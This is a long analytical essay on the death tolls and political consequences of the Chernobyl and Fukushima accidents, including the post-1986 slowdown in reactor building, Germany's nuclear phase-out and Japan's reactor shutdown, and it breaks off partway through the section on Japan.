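In the early hours of 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine were running a safety test on Unit 4. The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design unstable at low power. *Chernobyl Is Still a Current Event, Forty Years Later* (Hinderstein, 2026) explains that Soviet authorities had hidden this flaw from the operators, who then did exactly the wrong thing. Explosions blew off the reactor's 2,000-ton cover and scattered about 50 tons of radioactive material, according to Reason's *Chernobyl Was a Communist Disaster Not a Nuclear One* (2026). Soviet officials waited 36 hours before ordering an evacuation and admitted the accident only on 28 April, after Swedish monitors had detected the radiation.

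Chernobyl was weak evidence about the safety of reactors in France or the United States. Those reactors have containment buildings, and they lose power when their cooling water boils away, whereas Chernobyl's RBMK reactor could gain power. Few people who heard the news in 1986 knew about these differences.

About 30 workers and firefighters died within months, most of them from radiation sickness. Thousands of people who had drunk contaminated milk as children later developed thyroid cancer, which was fatal in 1 or 2% of cases. Higher death tolls are based almost entirely on projections. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and the three worst-affected governments, estimated that up to 4,000 of the 600,000 most exposed people would eventually die from their exposure. The World Health Organization raised this to as many as 9,000 by including less contaminated parts of Belarus,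 Russia and Ukraine. Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues (2006) estimated about 16,000 deaths across Europe by 2065, with a range of under 7,000 to 38,000. Greenpeace's estimate was about 93,000.

The higher figures depend heavily on the linear no-threshold assumption, which holds that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose and that no dose is completely safe. Researchers can then estimate deaths with a simple multiplication:

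$$\text{deaths} = 0.05 \times \text{number of people} \times \text{average dose in sieverts}$$

The 0.05 is a commonly used risk of death of about 5% per sievert. If 100 people each receive 1 sievert, the formula gives five deaths. It also gives five deaths if 100,000 people each receive 1 millisievert, a thousandth as much. The table applies the formula to average doses up to 2005, taken from UNSCEAR, the UN's scientific committee on radiation.

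| Group | People | Average dose (millisieverts) | Projected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-up workers | 530,000 | 117 | 3,100 |
| Residents of contaminated areas | 6.4 million | 9 | 2,900 |
| Europeans outside Belarus, Russia and Ukraine | 500 million | 0.3 | 7,500 |

More than half of these deaths would occur among people whose extra dose over twenty years was about equal to six or seven weeks of natural radiation. Nobody could detect these deaths, because cancer will kill more than 100 million of those 500 million people anyway.

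The evidence on low doses is mixed. Among survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan, cancer rises roughly in a straight line with dose, but below about 100 millisieverts the increase is hard to tell from chance. A 2023 study of about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States found that risk rose even at low doses built up over years, which supports the assumption that risk is proportional to dose even at low levels. UNSCEAR still advises against multiplying very small doses by very large populations to predict deaths. The assumption is a sensible basis for safety rules, but the predicted toll of 16,000 is much less certain than the 30 early deaths.

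Fear of radiation also did harm. Scientific American describes a survey of Ukrainians 20 years after the accident, in which an extra dose equal to one year of natural radiation was associated with lower life satisfaction and more diagnosed mental disorders.

### Reactor growth in 34 countries

In a preliminary draft, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) compared how fast 34 countries added reactors before and after Chernobyl. They counted 15 of the countries as democracies, based on a standard index for 1985. The table shows the change in the average number of operating reactors added per country each year.

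| | No adjustment | Adjusted for income | Adjusted for national trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 countries | −0.30 | −0.68 | −0.61 |
| 15 democracies | −0.70 | −1.19 | −1.01 |
| 19 other countries | +0.01 | −0.28 | −0.30 |

After Chernobyl, reactor growth fell far more in democracies, which had 294 of the world's 363 reactors in 1985, than elsewhere. Makarin and colleagues suspect that fossil-fuel interests used public fear to turn elected politicians against nuclear power.

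This comparison is seriously flawed because it counts reactors in operation, and reactors take years to build. Among reactors that joined a grid between 1986 and 1990, the median construction time was 93 months worldwide and 146 months in the United States, according to the IAEA. A typical reactor that opened in 1990 had been under construction since about 1982, and its owner had ordered it even earlier. Construction starts better reflect what companies and governments were deciding at the time.

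| Years | Construction starts per year | New reactors joining a grid per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1971–75 | 30.4 | 18.6 |
| 1976–80 | 27.2 | 17.2 |
| 1981–85 | 16.4 | 26.2 |
| 1986–90 | 7.8 | 17.0 |
| 1991–95 | 2.2 | 5.8 |

Reactor construction starts peaked at 43 in 1976 and had dropped to 13 by 1984. Reactor openings peaked at 33 a year in 1984 and 1985, as companies finished projects from the 1970s. Openings would have fallen sharply in the late 1980s even without the Chernobyl accident.

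Makarin and colleagues also describe an immediate drop in growth after the accident, but this is hard to see in the yearly figures. The number of reactors in operation rose by 27 in 1985, by 26 in 1986, and by 18, 9 and 4 over the next three years. This looks more like a gradual slowdown as reactors already under construction were finished and fewer new ones were started.

The dates of reactor orders damage the American part of the argument even more. Makarin and colleagues extrapolate from the earlier trend and conclude that the United States lost 173 reactors after Chernobyl. The economist Alex Tabarrok, in Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), likewise wrote that the disaster ended American reactor construction. Chernobyl may have discouraged American utilities from ordering again, but it can't have stopped a boom that had ended by 1978. Poberejsky and Gex also blame Three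 Mile Island for largely the same missing reactors.

Reactor building had slowed in Western Europe too. According to Energy Transition, a website on German energy policy, France was the only country there still ordering many reactors well into the 1980s. France was also running out of demand for new ones, since nuclear power supplied about 75% of its electricity by 1990.

Construction starts fell by half after 1986 and had almost stopped by the early 1990s. If companies had kept starting 16.4 reactors a year, they would have started about 114 more between 1986 and 1995 than they did. But starts had already fallen by 40% between the late 1970s and the early 1980s. If they had kept falling by 40% every five years, the shortfall would be only about 29. The collapse of the Soviet economy must account for some of the shortfall in either estimate, but neither estimate includes reactors that builders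 abandoned during construction because of the accident.

The contrast between democracies and other countries is also weaker evidence than it looks. China went from 3 reactors in 1995 to 50 in 2020, and South Korea from 9 in 1990 to 24. Both count as non-democracies in the draft because of their governments in 1985, but South Korea became a democracy in 1987 and kept building. Electricity demand was also growing rapidly in both countries, unlike in most of the older democracies. The gap has lasted, though, and IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) counts ten construction starts in 2025, nine in China and one in Russia.

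### How 389 reactors became 318 million life years

To estimate the number of deaths, Makarin and colleagues first estimated how many reactors were never built. They multiplied the average fall of 0.301 reactors per country per year by 34 countries and 38 years, which gives 389. In effect, they assumed that the world would otherwise have kept adding about twelve reactors a year, its average pace from the late 1950s to 1985.

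They then used satellite measurements of haze from 2001 to 2020. In the estimate that excludes China, haze over the nearest city fell by about a fifth after a nuclear plant opened. They used a NASA formula to convert this into a drop in fine particles, and a University of Chicago index to convert that into a gain in life expectancy. Multiplying by the local population gave 816,058 life years per plant, and multiplying that by 389 gives roughly the 318 million in their headline.

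Makarin and colleagues write that this figure "should not be interpreted literally". Their pollution data begin about fifteen years after the accident, and a new plant today may replace more or less coal and gas than one would have in the 1980s. They also could not put a value on the meltdowns a larger fleet might have had. They offer the figure only to illustrate that the slowdown's harm to health was probably large.

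There are other reasons to be cautious about this total. It multiplies 389 reactors by 816,058 life years per plant, but many plants have several reactors. With two reactors per plant, the total would fall by half, to about 159 million life years. The Chicago index measures what people gain from breathing cleaner air permanently, but the average missing reactor would have run for only about 19 of the 38 years. The haze estimate also depends on a small number of places, because few entirely new nuclear plants opened outside China between 2001 and 2020.

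The index also assumes that harm from fine particles rises linearly with exposure, as in the linear no-threshold model for radiation. The evidence for harm at ordinary levels is much stronger for particles than for radiation. But anyone who counts coal's victims by adding up small risks across whole populations should count Chernobyl's the same way. Coal would still be far deadlier. Even Greenpeace's estimate of 93,000 deaths from Chernobyl is less than half of the roughly 215,000 deaths that 42 abandoned American reactors might have prevented by replacing coal.

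The slowdown may have made nuclear power less safe, because utilities kept old reactors running longer. Makarin and colleagues found that after Chernobyl the average reactor in a democracy became nearly four years older relative to those elsewhere. A database of nuclear incidents records more of them at older reactors.

### Fallout and the Green vote in Sweden

A study of Sweden provides cleaner evidence that the accident changed opinion. Most of the fallout there came down with rain, mainly on the night of 28 April, so some places received a lot and others almost none, regardless of their politics. Mehic (2023), in *The electoral consequences of environmental accidents*, compared aerial measurements of radioactive caesium with votes for the Green Party, which opposed nuclear power.

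The Greens' share of the national vote rose from 1.5% in 1985 to 5.5% in 1988, enough to enter parliament for the first time. Their vote rose more in places that had received more fallout. An increase of one standard deviation in caesium was associated with a Green vote 0.19 standard deviations higher in 1988. In places above a commonly used contamination threshold, the vote was about one standard deviation higher. The result barely changed when Mehic adjusted for how each place had voted in a 1980 referendum on nuclear power and for a mass die-off of seals in 1988 that also helped the Greens.

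In surveys, support for nuclear power also fell more in areas with heavy fallout. People there were more worried than others about cancer and the local environment, but no more worried about a major accident in Sweden. The link with fallout was somewhat stronger among regular readers of local newspapers. Sweden's radiation authority expects about 300 extra cancer deaths in the country over fifty years, so the worry about cancer had some basis, though the risk to any one person was tiny.

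Heavily contaminated areas had also leaned somewhat more Green in 1982 than in 1985. That difference was about half the size of the 1988 effect and could be due to chance, but it leaves a little doubt about the 1988 effect. The comparison measures only the extra effect of local fallout. Swedes everywhere had heard about Chernobyl, so the national effect on opinion was probably larger.

The effect of the fallout on votes and attitudes disappeared after 1994, and its effect on reactors was modest. Sweden had finished its last reactors by 1985. In 1988 its parliament voted to start closing reactors in the mid-1990s, but dropped that deadline in 1991. Six reactors were still running in 2023. The Greens' success also contributed to the government's decision in 1990 to introduce a carbon tax, which cut transport emissions by about 11%.

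### Donations, votes and miners' MPs

Fear could have had more effect on policy if someone with money exploited it. Makarin and colleagues examined 37,203 votes that members of Congress cast or missed on nuclear bills between 1979 and 2014. They compared each member's voting record with the member's donations from fossil-fuel companies in different years.

Before Chernobyl, members who received more of this money were less likely to vote against nuclear power and more likely to be absent. Afterwards, members who received more cast more anti-nuclear votes, mainly on bills where the result was close. On the 37 bills that most directly affected nuclear development, recipients were unusually supportive before the accident but not after it.

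Fossil-fuel companies also gave about 40% more in the 1986 election cycle, relative to other companies, and about 49% more over the following decade. But these increases are only marginally significant, and there was no clear rise among companies that gave anything. The price of oil had collapsed in early 1986, which gave oil companies other reasons to seek support in Congress.

It is hard to tell from these correlations whether the money changed votes or went to members who were changing their minds anyway. Some of the labels are debatable too. The example given of an anti-nuclear bill proposed building permanent stores for nuclear waste, which much of the industry wanted.

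The British evidence is more specific because mining unions openly sponsored some Labour members of parliament. After Chernobyl, these MPs each made about 1.5 more anti-nuclear speeches a year than expected from the trend among other MPs. The average MP made about one every four years. MPs sponsored by other unions showed no such increase, and the miners' MPs did not start talking more about health or clean water, so a general concern for safety probably doesn't explain the change.

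But the increase began in 1987, not in the months after the accident. That January a long public inquiry backed a new reactor at Sizewell, and the government approved it in March. Miners' MPs had good reason to attack the reactor even without Chernobyl. In the sample, 43% of anti-nuclear speeches mentioned coal and only 10% mentioned Chernobyl.

In an earlier version of the same research, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, Qian (2023) reported that the slowdown in democracies was greater where fossil fuel reserves were large. That fits the lobbying explanation, but cheap local coal or gas would also make reactors a worse investment. Opponents of nuclear power could also prefer coal without receiving money from the coal industry. Benson notes that several leading environmental thinkers of the period openly supported coal as the better option, at least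 for a while.

Lobbying probably weakened nuclear power politically after 1986, but American reactor orders had ended before Chernobyl, so lobbying prompted by the accident can't explain why they stopped.

### Fear and cost in different countries

Scientific American describes Chernobyl as one of several causes of the slowdown and blames much of it on slower growth in electricity demand. In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected that by 2016 the country would need as much electricity as 3,000 large reactors could produce. Actual demand in 2016 equalled the output of about 500. Reactors were also expensive, at $6 billion to $12 billion each in North America and Europe, partly because of stricter safety standards.

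In some countries, such as Italy, fear was clearly the main cause. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and their government then shut down working reactors it had already paid to build. Germany's government did not decide on its final phase-out until 2011, after Fukushima.

Britain is a better example of cost slowing reactor building. The Thatcher government approved Sizewell a year after Chernobyl and planned three more reactors like it. It dropped those three in 1989, when it tried to privatise the electricity industry and found that investors did not want to take on the costs of nuclear power.

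Ukraine had huge anti-nuclear protests in 1989, though The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown* attributes their size partly to anger at Soviet rule. Parliament banned new reactors in 1990 but lifted the ban in 1993 because the newly independent country was desperately short of energy. Ukraine came to rely on reactors for more than half of its electricity. The Wilson Center observes that countries closer to Chernobyl seem less affected by the memory of it.

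## Germany's nuclear phase-out

Germany closed 17 working reactors between 2011 and 2023. Construction costs explain much of the nuclear slowdown in other countries, but they can't explain these closures, because power companies had built the reactors decades earlier. Public opposition explains the closures much better, so Germany is probably the best case for testing whether anti-nuclear fear does more harm than reactors. Three economists estimated in 2019 that air pollution from the replacement generation was killing about 1,100 people a year. In later versions of their work, they estimated a much lower cost for the closures, and defenders of the policy point out that German emissions still fell.

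### From Wyhl to the last three reactors

In February 1975 farmers, winegrowers and students occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in the south-west, and the state government eventually gave up the project. Activists from this and later protests helped found the Green Party in 1980. Fallout from Chernobyl reached much of the country in 1986, and no new reactor opened after 1989.

The Greens entered the national government in 1998 as junior partners of Gerhard Schröder's Social Democrats. In June 2000 the coalition reached a deal with the power companies, signed in 2001, that limited how much more electricity each reactor could produce. The limits allowed each reactor about 32 years of operation over its lifetime, so the last one would close in about 2022. A 2002 law put the deal into effect and banned new reactors. The coalition also passed a law in 2000 guaranteeing wind and solar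 producers a fixed price above the market rate.

Angela Merkel's centre-right coalition relaxed the phase-out deal in late 2010, giving the older reactors about eight more years and the newer ones about fourteen. On 11 March 2011, the Fukushima accident began in Japan. About 250,000 Germans joined protests over the next few weeks. Merkel's government took eight older reactors offline almost immediately, but her party lost the state of Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed for 58 years, to a coalition led by the Greens. That summer, parliament voted to close every reactor by the end of 2022.

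The government made this decision without a cost-benefit assessment, according to the Toulouse School of Economics paper *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany*. The government's own safety experts had reported in May that German reactors were better protected than Fukushima's against floods and power cuts. Merkel, a physicist, said she had changed her mind because the accident had happened in a country as technically advanced as Japan. It was reasonable to trust official risk estimates less after Fukushima, but that alone didn't show closing the reactors would be safer than keeping them. Britain's government kept planning new reactors after the accident, a difference that Johnstone and Stirling (2015) called arguably the most striking contrast in European energy politics.

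The eight reactors never restarted. One more closed in 2015, one in 2017 and one in 2019, and three closed at the end of 2021. The government kept the last three open for a few extra months because Russia had cut off gas supplies, and they shut down on 15 April 2023.

### What ran in place of the reactors

In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2019), Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha studied the ten reactors that had closed by 2017. They first compared the year before 15 March 2011 with the year after, at similar levels of demand. Nuclear output fell by about 5 gigawatts. Hard coal plants produced 2 to 3 gigawatts more, and gas plants about 2 gigawatts more. When demand was low, plants burning lignite, a soft, dirty brown coal, also produced about 1 gigawatt more.

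A before-and-after comparison becomes less reliable over longer periods. Coal became cheaper and gas more expensive between 2011 and 2015, so coal plants would have run more even with all the reactors open. Germany also roughly doubled its renewable capacity between 2010 and 2017. To separate these changes from the effect of the closures, Jarvis and his co-authors used a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees.

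They trained it on about 4.5 million records, each showing how hard one plant was running in one hour. The model predicted how hard a plant would run from the weather, the plant's fuel costs, the other plants available, and the demand that wind and solar didn't meet. They treated each cross-border power line as another plant, so the model could also predict imports and exports.

They then assumed that the closed reactors would have run at 80% of capacity, subtracted that electricity from the demand left for other plants, and predicted every plant's output again. Their estimate of the closures' effect is the difference between the two predictions.

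Hourly records for individual plants begin only in 2015, so the training data contain no hours with the first eight reactors running. They do contain many windy hours, when coal and gas plants needed to supply about as little electricity as they would have with ten more reactors. These hours are a sensible substitute, but wind power fluctuates while reactors run steadily, and some coal plants might have closed for good if the reactors had stayed. In tests on data held back from training, the model explained 61% of the variation in plants' hourly output and 93% of the variation in their annual output, so its yearly totals are much more reliable than its predictions for a particular hour.

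Jarvis and colleagues estimated that the closures removed 53.2 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal replaced more than half of this (28.5 terawatt-hours), while net imports rose by 10.2 terawatt-hours and gas generation by 8.3. Germany was a net exporter of electricity throughout these years, so the rise in net imports mostly means that it exported less than it otherwise would have. They also estimated that the closures raised carbon dioxide emissions from German power plants by 36.3 million tonnes a year, or 13%, and wholesale electricity prices by about 4%.

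The estimate compares the closures with a scenario in which Germany kept its reactors running. The 2002 law would have closed the oldest ones within a few years anyway, so much of the harm comes from the longer campaign against nuclear power rather than the reaction to Fukushima.

### From pollution to deaths

To estimate deaths, Jarvis and his co-authors multiplied each plant's extra output by its emission rates for sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and particles, then by the harm per tonne. They took the harm figures from work on about 400 large coal plants published by Europe Beyond Coal, a campaign group, and gave each German plant the figure for the nearest plant in that work. They estimated about 1,100 extra deaths a year, around 80% of them from hard coal.

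Because a campaign against coal supplied some of the inputs, it helps that they also tried a different method. They measured how much pollution rose at the three monitors nearest each plant when it ran harder, and converted the increase into deaths:

$$\text{extra deaths} = N \times m \times \left(1 - e^{-\rho \Delta}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of people exposed, $m$ is their yearly death rate, $\Delta$ is the extra pollution, and $\rho$ is how steeply deaths rise with pollution. A large European study found that death rates were 7% higher for every 5 extra micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air, which makes $\rho$ about 0.0135. In a city of a million where 11,000 people die each year, one extra microgram per cubic metre would account for about 150 of the deaths.

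This method produced an estimate of about half as much harm, equivalent to roughly 540 deaths a year. The estimate is probably too low, because it includes only people living within 20 kilometres of a plant, and fine particles can travel hundreds of kilometres. Neither method includes deaths from plants in neighbouring countries that increased their output to supply Germany.

### Why the cost fell from $12 billion to €3 billion

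The 2019 paper put the social cost of the closures at $12.2 billion a year. Deaths, valued at $7.9 million each, made up $8.7 billion of this. Climate damage added $1.8 billion, higher running costs $1.6 billion and illness $0.2 billion. Jarvis and his co-authors estimated the benefits of less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents at only $0.2 billion.

The version published in an economics journal in 2022, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, estimates the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year. An intermediate draft in Jarvis's doctoral thesis, *Studies in Empirical Policy Evaluation* (2020), shows which assumptions can lower the figure that far.

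| | 2019 working paper | 2020 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Years of data | 2010–17 | 2010–19 |
| Nuclear electricity lost (TWh a year) | 53.2 | 56.4 |
| Extra hard coal (TWh) | 28.5 | 17.1 |
| Extra net imports (TWh) | 10.2 | 14.0 |
| Extra wind and solar (TWh) | 0 | 15.0 |
| Extra deaths a year | 1,100 | 700 |
| Value of preventing one death | $7.9 million | €2.56 million |
| Climate damage | $1.8 billion | Left out |
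| Total cost a year | $12.2 billion | €3.0 billion |

Most of the drop comes from the value placed on a life. Pricing the original 1,100 deaths at €2.56 million each would cut the total by about €5 billion with nothing else changed. The estimated deaths fell by only about a third, mainly because the thesis assumes that Germany built some of its wind and solar farms in response to the closures. The thesis's own check against pollution monitors gives a lower toll, about 370 deaths a year. (Its conclusion still prints the old $12 billion and 1,100 deaths, apparently left over from the earlier draft.)

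Jarvis left out climate damage because the European Union caps emissions from power plants. If German plants use more of the permits, other companies in Europe have to emit less. But the EU had a large surplus of permits in the 2010s and later decided to cancel part of it. Burning more coal in Germany left fewer permits to cancel, so some of the extra carbon dioxide added to total emissions. The climate damage from the phase-out was therefore more than zero, but probably less than the 2019 estimate, which counted all of the extra carbon dioxide.

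No single value of a life is correct. American agencies use figures closer to the higher one. With a value of €6.7 million, the thesis puts the pollution cost at €5.4 billion a year. Comparing numbers of deaths directly avoids having to choose a value, at least for part of the question.

### How bad would an accident have to be?

A precaution that itself kills people saves lives overall only if

$$p \times D > C$$

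where $p$ is the yearly chance of the disaster it prevents, $D$ is the number of deaths in that disaster, and $C$ is the number of people the precaution kills each year. Take 1,100 for $C$ and 4,000 for $D$, the Chernobyl Forum's projection for the most exposed people. Then $p$ has to exceed 27.5%, so the ten closed reactors would have needed to cause a Chernobyl about every four years. The table shows how often they would have needed to cause an accident under other assumptions.

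| Deaths in one accident | 1,100 pollution deaths a year | 700 a year | 370 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | Every 4 years | Every 6 years | Every 11 years |
| 16,000 | Every 15 years | Every 23 years | Every 43 years |
| 93,000 | Every 85 years | Every 133 years | Every 251 years |

By 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, with two very large accidents, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, ten reactors would have one such accident about every 725 years. Even if each killed 93,000 people, Greenpeace's figure for Chernobyl, the average would be about 130 deaths a year, well below the lowest estimate of deaths from pollution. Two accidents give only a rough estimate of the rate, and the oldest German reactors may have been riskier than average. But even with the death toll most favourable to closure, the rate would have to be about three times as high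 for accident deaths to reach the lowest pollution estimate.

Deaths are only part of the harm from a nuclear accident. Fukushima forced well over 100,000 people from their homes, and the highest estimates of its cost are around $750 billion. Jarvis and his co-authors therefore ran a similar test using monetary costs. They assumed that the reactors would otherwise have closed ten years later than planned, which gives 21 years of costs, from 2011 to 2032. At $12 billion a year, the total is about $250 billion, so the closures break even if the chance of an accident on Fukushima's scale in Germany over that time was one in three. At the thesis's estimate of €3 billion a year, a chance of one in ten is enough.

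The actual chance was probably much lower. Spencer Wheatley and colleagues estimated that the world has a 50% chance of an accident at least as bad as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors, so its chance of such an accident over 21 years was about 1% at most.

The result is less one-sided in money than in deaths. On the thesis's figures, the closures would roughly break even if an accident in Germany cost ten times as much as Fukushima. Such an accident would cost more than Germany produces in a year, but the figure isn't absurd. Biblis, one of the closed plants, is about 60 kilometres from Frankfurt, whereas the wind blew most of Fukushima's radioactive material out to sea. A government that cared much more about rare catastrophes than about steady losses might also accept the closures, though Jarvis and his co-authors think this would require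 an extreme aversion to risk.

Nuclear waste doesn't change the conclusion much. Germany has to store its existing waste whether or not it closes reactors, so closing them only avoids adding more. The thesis puts the combined cost of waste and accident risk at €3 per megawatt-hour. Even at ten times that figure, the phase-out has a net cost of more than €1 billion a year.

### Emissions fell anyway

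Defenders of the phase-out can point out that German greenhouse gas emissions fell by more than a quarter between 2010 and 2023. Annual nuclear output fell by about 134 terawatt-hours over that period, but annual renewable output grew by about 167 terawatt-hours, and coal generation roughly halved. People who warned in 2011 that Germany would have to choose between closing its reactors and cutting its emissions were wrong.

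The exit may also have made the growth of renewables possible. Because the reactors were closing, investors could expect room on the grid for wind and solar. The movement that fought reactors at Wyhl also produced the party that helped write the renewable energy law of 2000. By 2010 Germany had over 40% of the world's solar capacity, and its subsidies helped manufacturers reach the scale that made panels cheap for everyone. If the anti-nuclear movement deserves even a little credit for cheap solar power, the worldwide benefit could be larger than all the harm from German coal smoke.

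This is a strong defence of the movement but a much weaker defence of the closures, because the coalition could have kept the subsidies without closing the reactors. The renewable energy law came eleven years before Fukushima, and Germany was already installing solar panels at a record pace in 2010, when all 17 reactors were open and the government had just extended their operating lives.

The closures may still have sped up renewables somewhat. Jarvis assumes in the thesis that they added 30 terawatt-hours a year by 2020, because Germany raised its legal target for renewable electricity from 30% to 35% after Fukushima. That figure is probably too high, since Merkel's government had already announced the 35% goal in September 2010, in the same plan that extended the reactors' lives. Assuming 60 terawatt-hours instead nearly eliminates the extra pollution by the end of the period, but it hardly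 changes the total cost, because someone has to pay for the additional wind and solar farms.

Germany's emissions fell, but it could have burned far less coal if it had kept its reactors. Coal generation was about the same in 2017 as in 2010, even though renewable capacity had doubled, because much of the new wind and solar power was in effect replacing reactors instead of coal. Deschenes (2022) says in *Out of phase* that coal and imports still filled most of the gap left by the reactors in 2019, even after allowing for faster investment in renewables. In 2023 German coal plants produced about 130 terawatt-hours, slightly less than the reactors had produced in 2010. Keeping every reactor wouldn't have replaced all of that coal power, because some of the nuclear electricity would have displaced gas or been exported.

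*The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, a separate analysis of hourly generation covering all 17 reactors, estimates that the phase-out caused 230 million tonnes of avoidable emissions and 5,800 avoidable deaths. Averaged over the twelve years from 2011 to 2023, that is about 480 deaths a year, which is between the thesis's two estimates. The analysis also estimates that fossil fuels would have supplied 26.6% of Germany's electricity in 2023 with the reactors, instead of 46.9%. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of keeping the reactors, since the seven oldest would have closed by about 2020 even under Merkel's extension.

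The four companies that owned the reactors had less reason to fight the closures because they also owned many fossil-fuel plants. The 2019 paper estimates that the closures raised yearly profits by $0.4 billion at lignite plants and $0.3 billion at hard coal plants. Keeping the reactors open would also have meant paying a tax on nuclear fuel and investing about €500 million in each one.

Voters supported the policy too. In a survey published in 2015, 81% of Germans were in favour. Deschenes suggests that many people didn't know the costs, and that deaths from air pollution are hard to trace to a particular power station, whereas anyone can see who is to blame for a nuclear accident. Many Germans also remembered being afraid after Chernobyl.

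### The last closures and the debate of 2026

The three reactors that closed in April 2023 had supplied about 6% of Germany's electricity. Comparing 2023 with 2022 doesn't prove much about the effect of closing them, because 2022 was such an unusual year. Gas was extremely expensive and many French reactors were out of service, so German coal plants had run hard to supply both countries. Defenders of the exit still took the fall in coal generation in 2023, of more than a quarter, as proof that the closures did no harm. Critics pointed out that Germany had gone from a large net exporter of electricity to a net importer.

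The thesis's ratio of about 12 deaths per terawatt-hour of lost nuclear power would imply around 400 deaths a year from closing these three reactors. That is probably too high for 2023, since coal plants had become cleaner and more wind and solar power was available to fill the gap. But the three were among Germany's newest reactors, and they closed during an energy crisis while coal plants were still running. It is hard to find a good safety or climate argument for closing them first. Public opinion had also turned by then, and 59% of Germans polled that month said the closure was wrong.

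Germans are now debating whether to reverse the policy. In March 2026 the far-right party Alternative for Germany proposed restarting reactors, which veterans of the anti-nuclear movement firmly oppose, according to Taiwan's Central News Agency. In June a group of former plant managers and nuclear engineers wrote to the government that reactivation was "technically feasible and sensible" (World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026)). The group knows the plants well but is hardly neutral, and the owners had begun dismantling the reactors years earlier.

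Others would prefer to build small modular reactors, which factories could in principle produce in series. ntv's *Reiches Fachleute zweifeln offenbar an Mini-AKW* (2026) reports that specialists in the economy ministry think these are not yet ready for the market. In November another group of experts called for a new energy policy that includes nuclear power, according to Euronews' *Kernenergie* (2026). Germany is also becoming more isolated in Europe. Heatmap News' *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) reports that pro-nuclear parties are set to lead in Spain, which leaves Germany as the big open question.

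The deaths attributed to the phase-out in the 2010s are a poor guide to how many a restart would prevent. The reactors closed in that decade were already running and mostly displaced coal. A restarted or new reactor would need large investments and several years of work, and German law requires the last coal plants to close by 2038. The longer a restart takes, the less coal there will be for it to replace.

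## Japan's reactor shutdown after Fukushima

Japan, where the accident happened, shut down its reactors much faster than Germany did. It had 54 reactors in March 2011 and none running 14 months later. Radiation from the accident has killed few people, if any, but the evacuation probably killed about 2,000. Three economists estimate that the shutdown caused several thousand more deaths, because higher electricity prices led people to heat their homes less. The shutdown was partly panic, but the accident had also given Japan good reason to distrust its nuclear regulator.

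### The accident and the radiation

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off Japan's north-east coast. The three reactors then running at Fukushima Daiichi, a six-reactor plant owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), shut down automatically. The earthquake cut the plant's outside power supply, and less than an hour later a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded most of the backup generators. Without electricity the operators couldn't cool the fuel, and three cores melted. The overheated fuel rods reacted with steam to produce hydrogen, which exploded in three of the reactor buildings between 12 and 15 March.

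By March 2026, Japan's Reconstruction Agency had counted 19,787 dead and 2,549 missing from the whole disaster. About nine in ten of them died in the earthquake and tsunami, or in the aftermath elsewhere, from causes unconnected with the plant.

UNSCEAR, the UN's radiation committee, found no harm to residents' health that it could attribute directly to radiation, and expected any rise in cancer to be too small to detect, according to the UN Information Service (2021). A rise that small could still include some deaths. John Ten Hoeve and Mark Jacobson (2012) used the linear no-threshold assumption to project about 130 deaths, with a range of 15 to 1,100. This projection has the same weakness as the higher estimates of Chernobyl's death toll. In 2018 the Japanese government accepted one plant worker's death from lung cancer as work-related, under compensation rules that don't require proof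 that radiation was the cause.

The main dispute is over thyroid cancer. Doctors examined about 300,000 young people in Fukushima Prefecture with ultrasound and found far more cases than expected. UNSCEAR attributes the increase to the screening, which picks up tiny tumours that might never have caused symptoms. Similarly, diagnoses in South Korea rose about fifteenfold after doctors began screening healthy adults, while deaths from thyroid cancer hardly changed. Kataoka's *UNSCEAR 2020 Annual Report*, written for a Japanese anti-nuclear group, calls UNSCEAR's assessment "unilateral", and a few epidemiologists think part of the increase is real. Screening is the more convincing explanation, because children's thyroid doses were much lower than at Chernobyl.

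### Deaths from the evacuation

At the peak, 164,865 people from Fukushima Prefecture were living away from home, according to the prefecture's July 2026 recovery report. Some had lost their houses to the tsunami or had left without an evacuation order. In May 2026, 22,625 were still away.

Japanese municipalities certify a death as "disaster-related" if the disaster hastened it indirectly, for example through exhaustion, interrupted medical care or suicide. According to the Reconstruction Agency's annual count, they had certified 2,350 such deaths in Fukushima Prefecture by the end of 2025, 2,112 of them among people over 65. Dozens of the 2,350 were patients from one hospital near the plant who died during or soon after a chaotic evacuation.

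The agency doesn't separate deaths caused by the nuclear evacuation from those caused by the tsunami, but the neighbouring prefectures offer a rough comparison. Miyagi and Iwate lost about 16,500 people in the disaster itself and later certified 1,404 related deaths, or 8.5 for every 100. Fukushima Prefecture lost about 1,800 people directly, so at the same rate it would have had about 150 related deaths. The remaining 2,200 or so were probably caused by the nuclear accident. This estimate could be somewhat too high if Fukushima's municipalities certified deaths more generously.

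Many of these people might have lived longer if they had stayed. Ian Waddington and colleagues (2017) compared the cost of relocating people with the life expectancy they gained by avoiding radiation, and concluded that none of the long-term relocation was justified. But in March 2011 officials didn't know how much radioactive material would escape or which way the wind would blow. One government scenario included the evacuation of greater Tokyo. It was reasonable at first to move healthy people who lived near the plant, but much less reasonable to move frail patients without doctors or heated buses, or to keep whole towns away for years.

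### Higher prices and colder homes

The other reactors shut down for routine inspections, without a law ordering them to close. Each had to stop for one about every 13 months, and after the accident the national and local governments were unwilling to approve many restarts. The last running reactor stopped in May 2012. Two at the Ohi plant then ran for about a year, but no reactor returned to long-term operation until August 2015.

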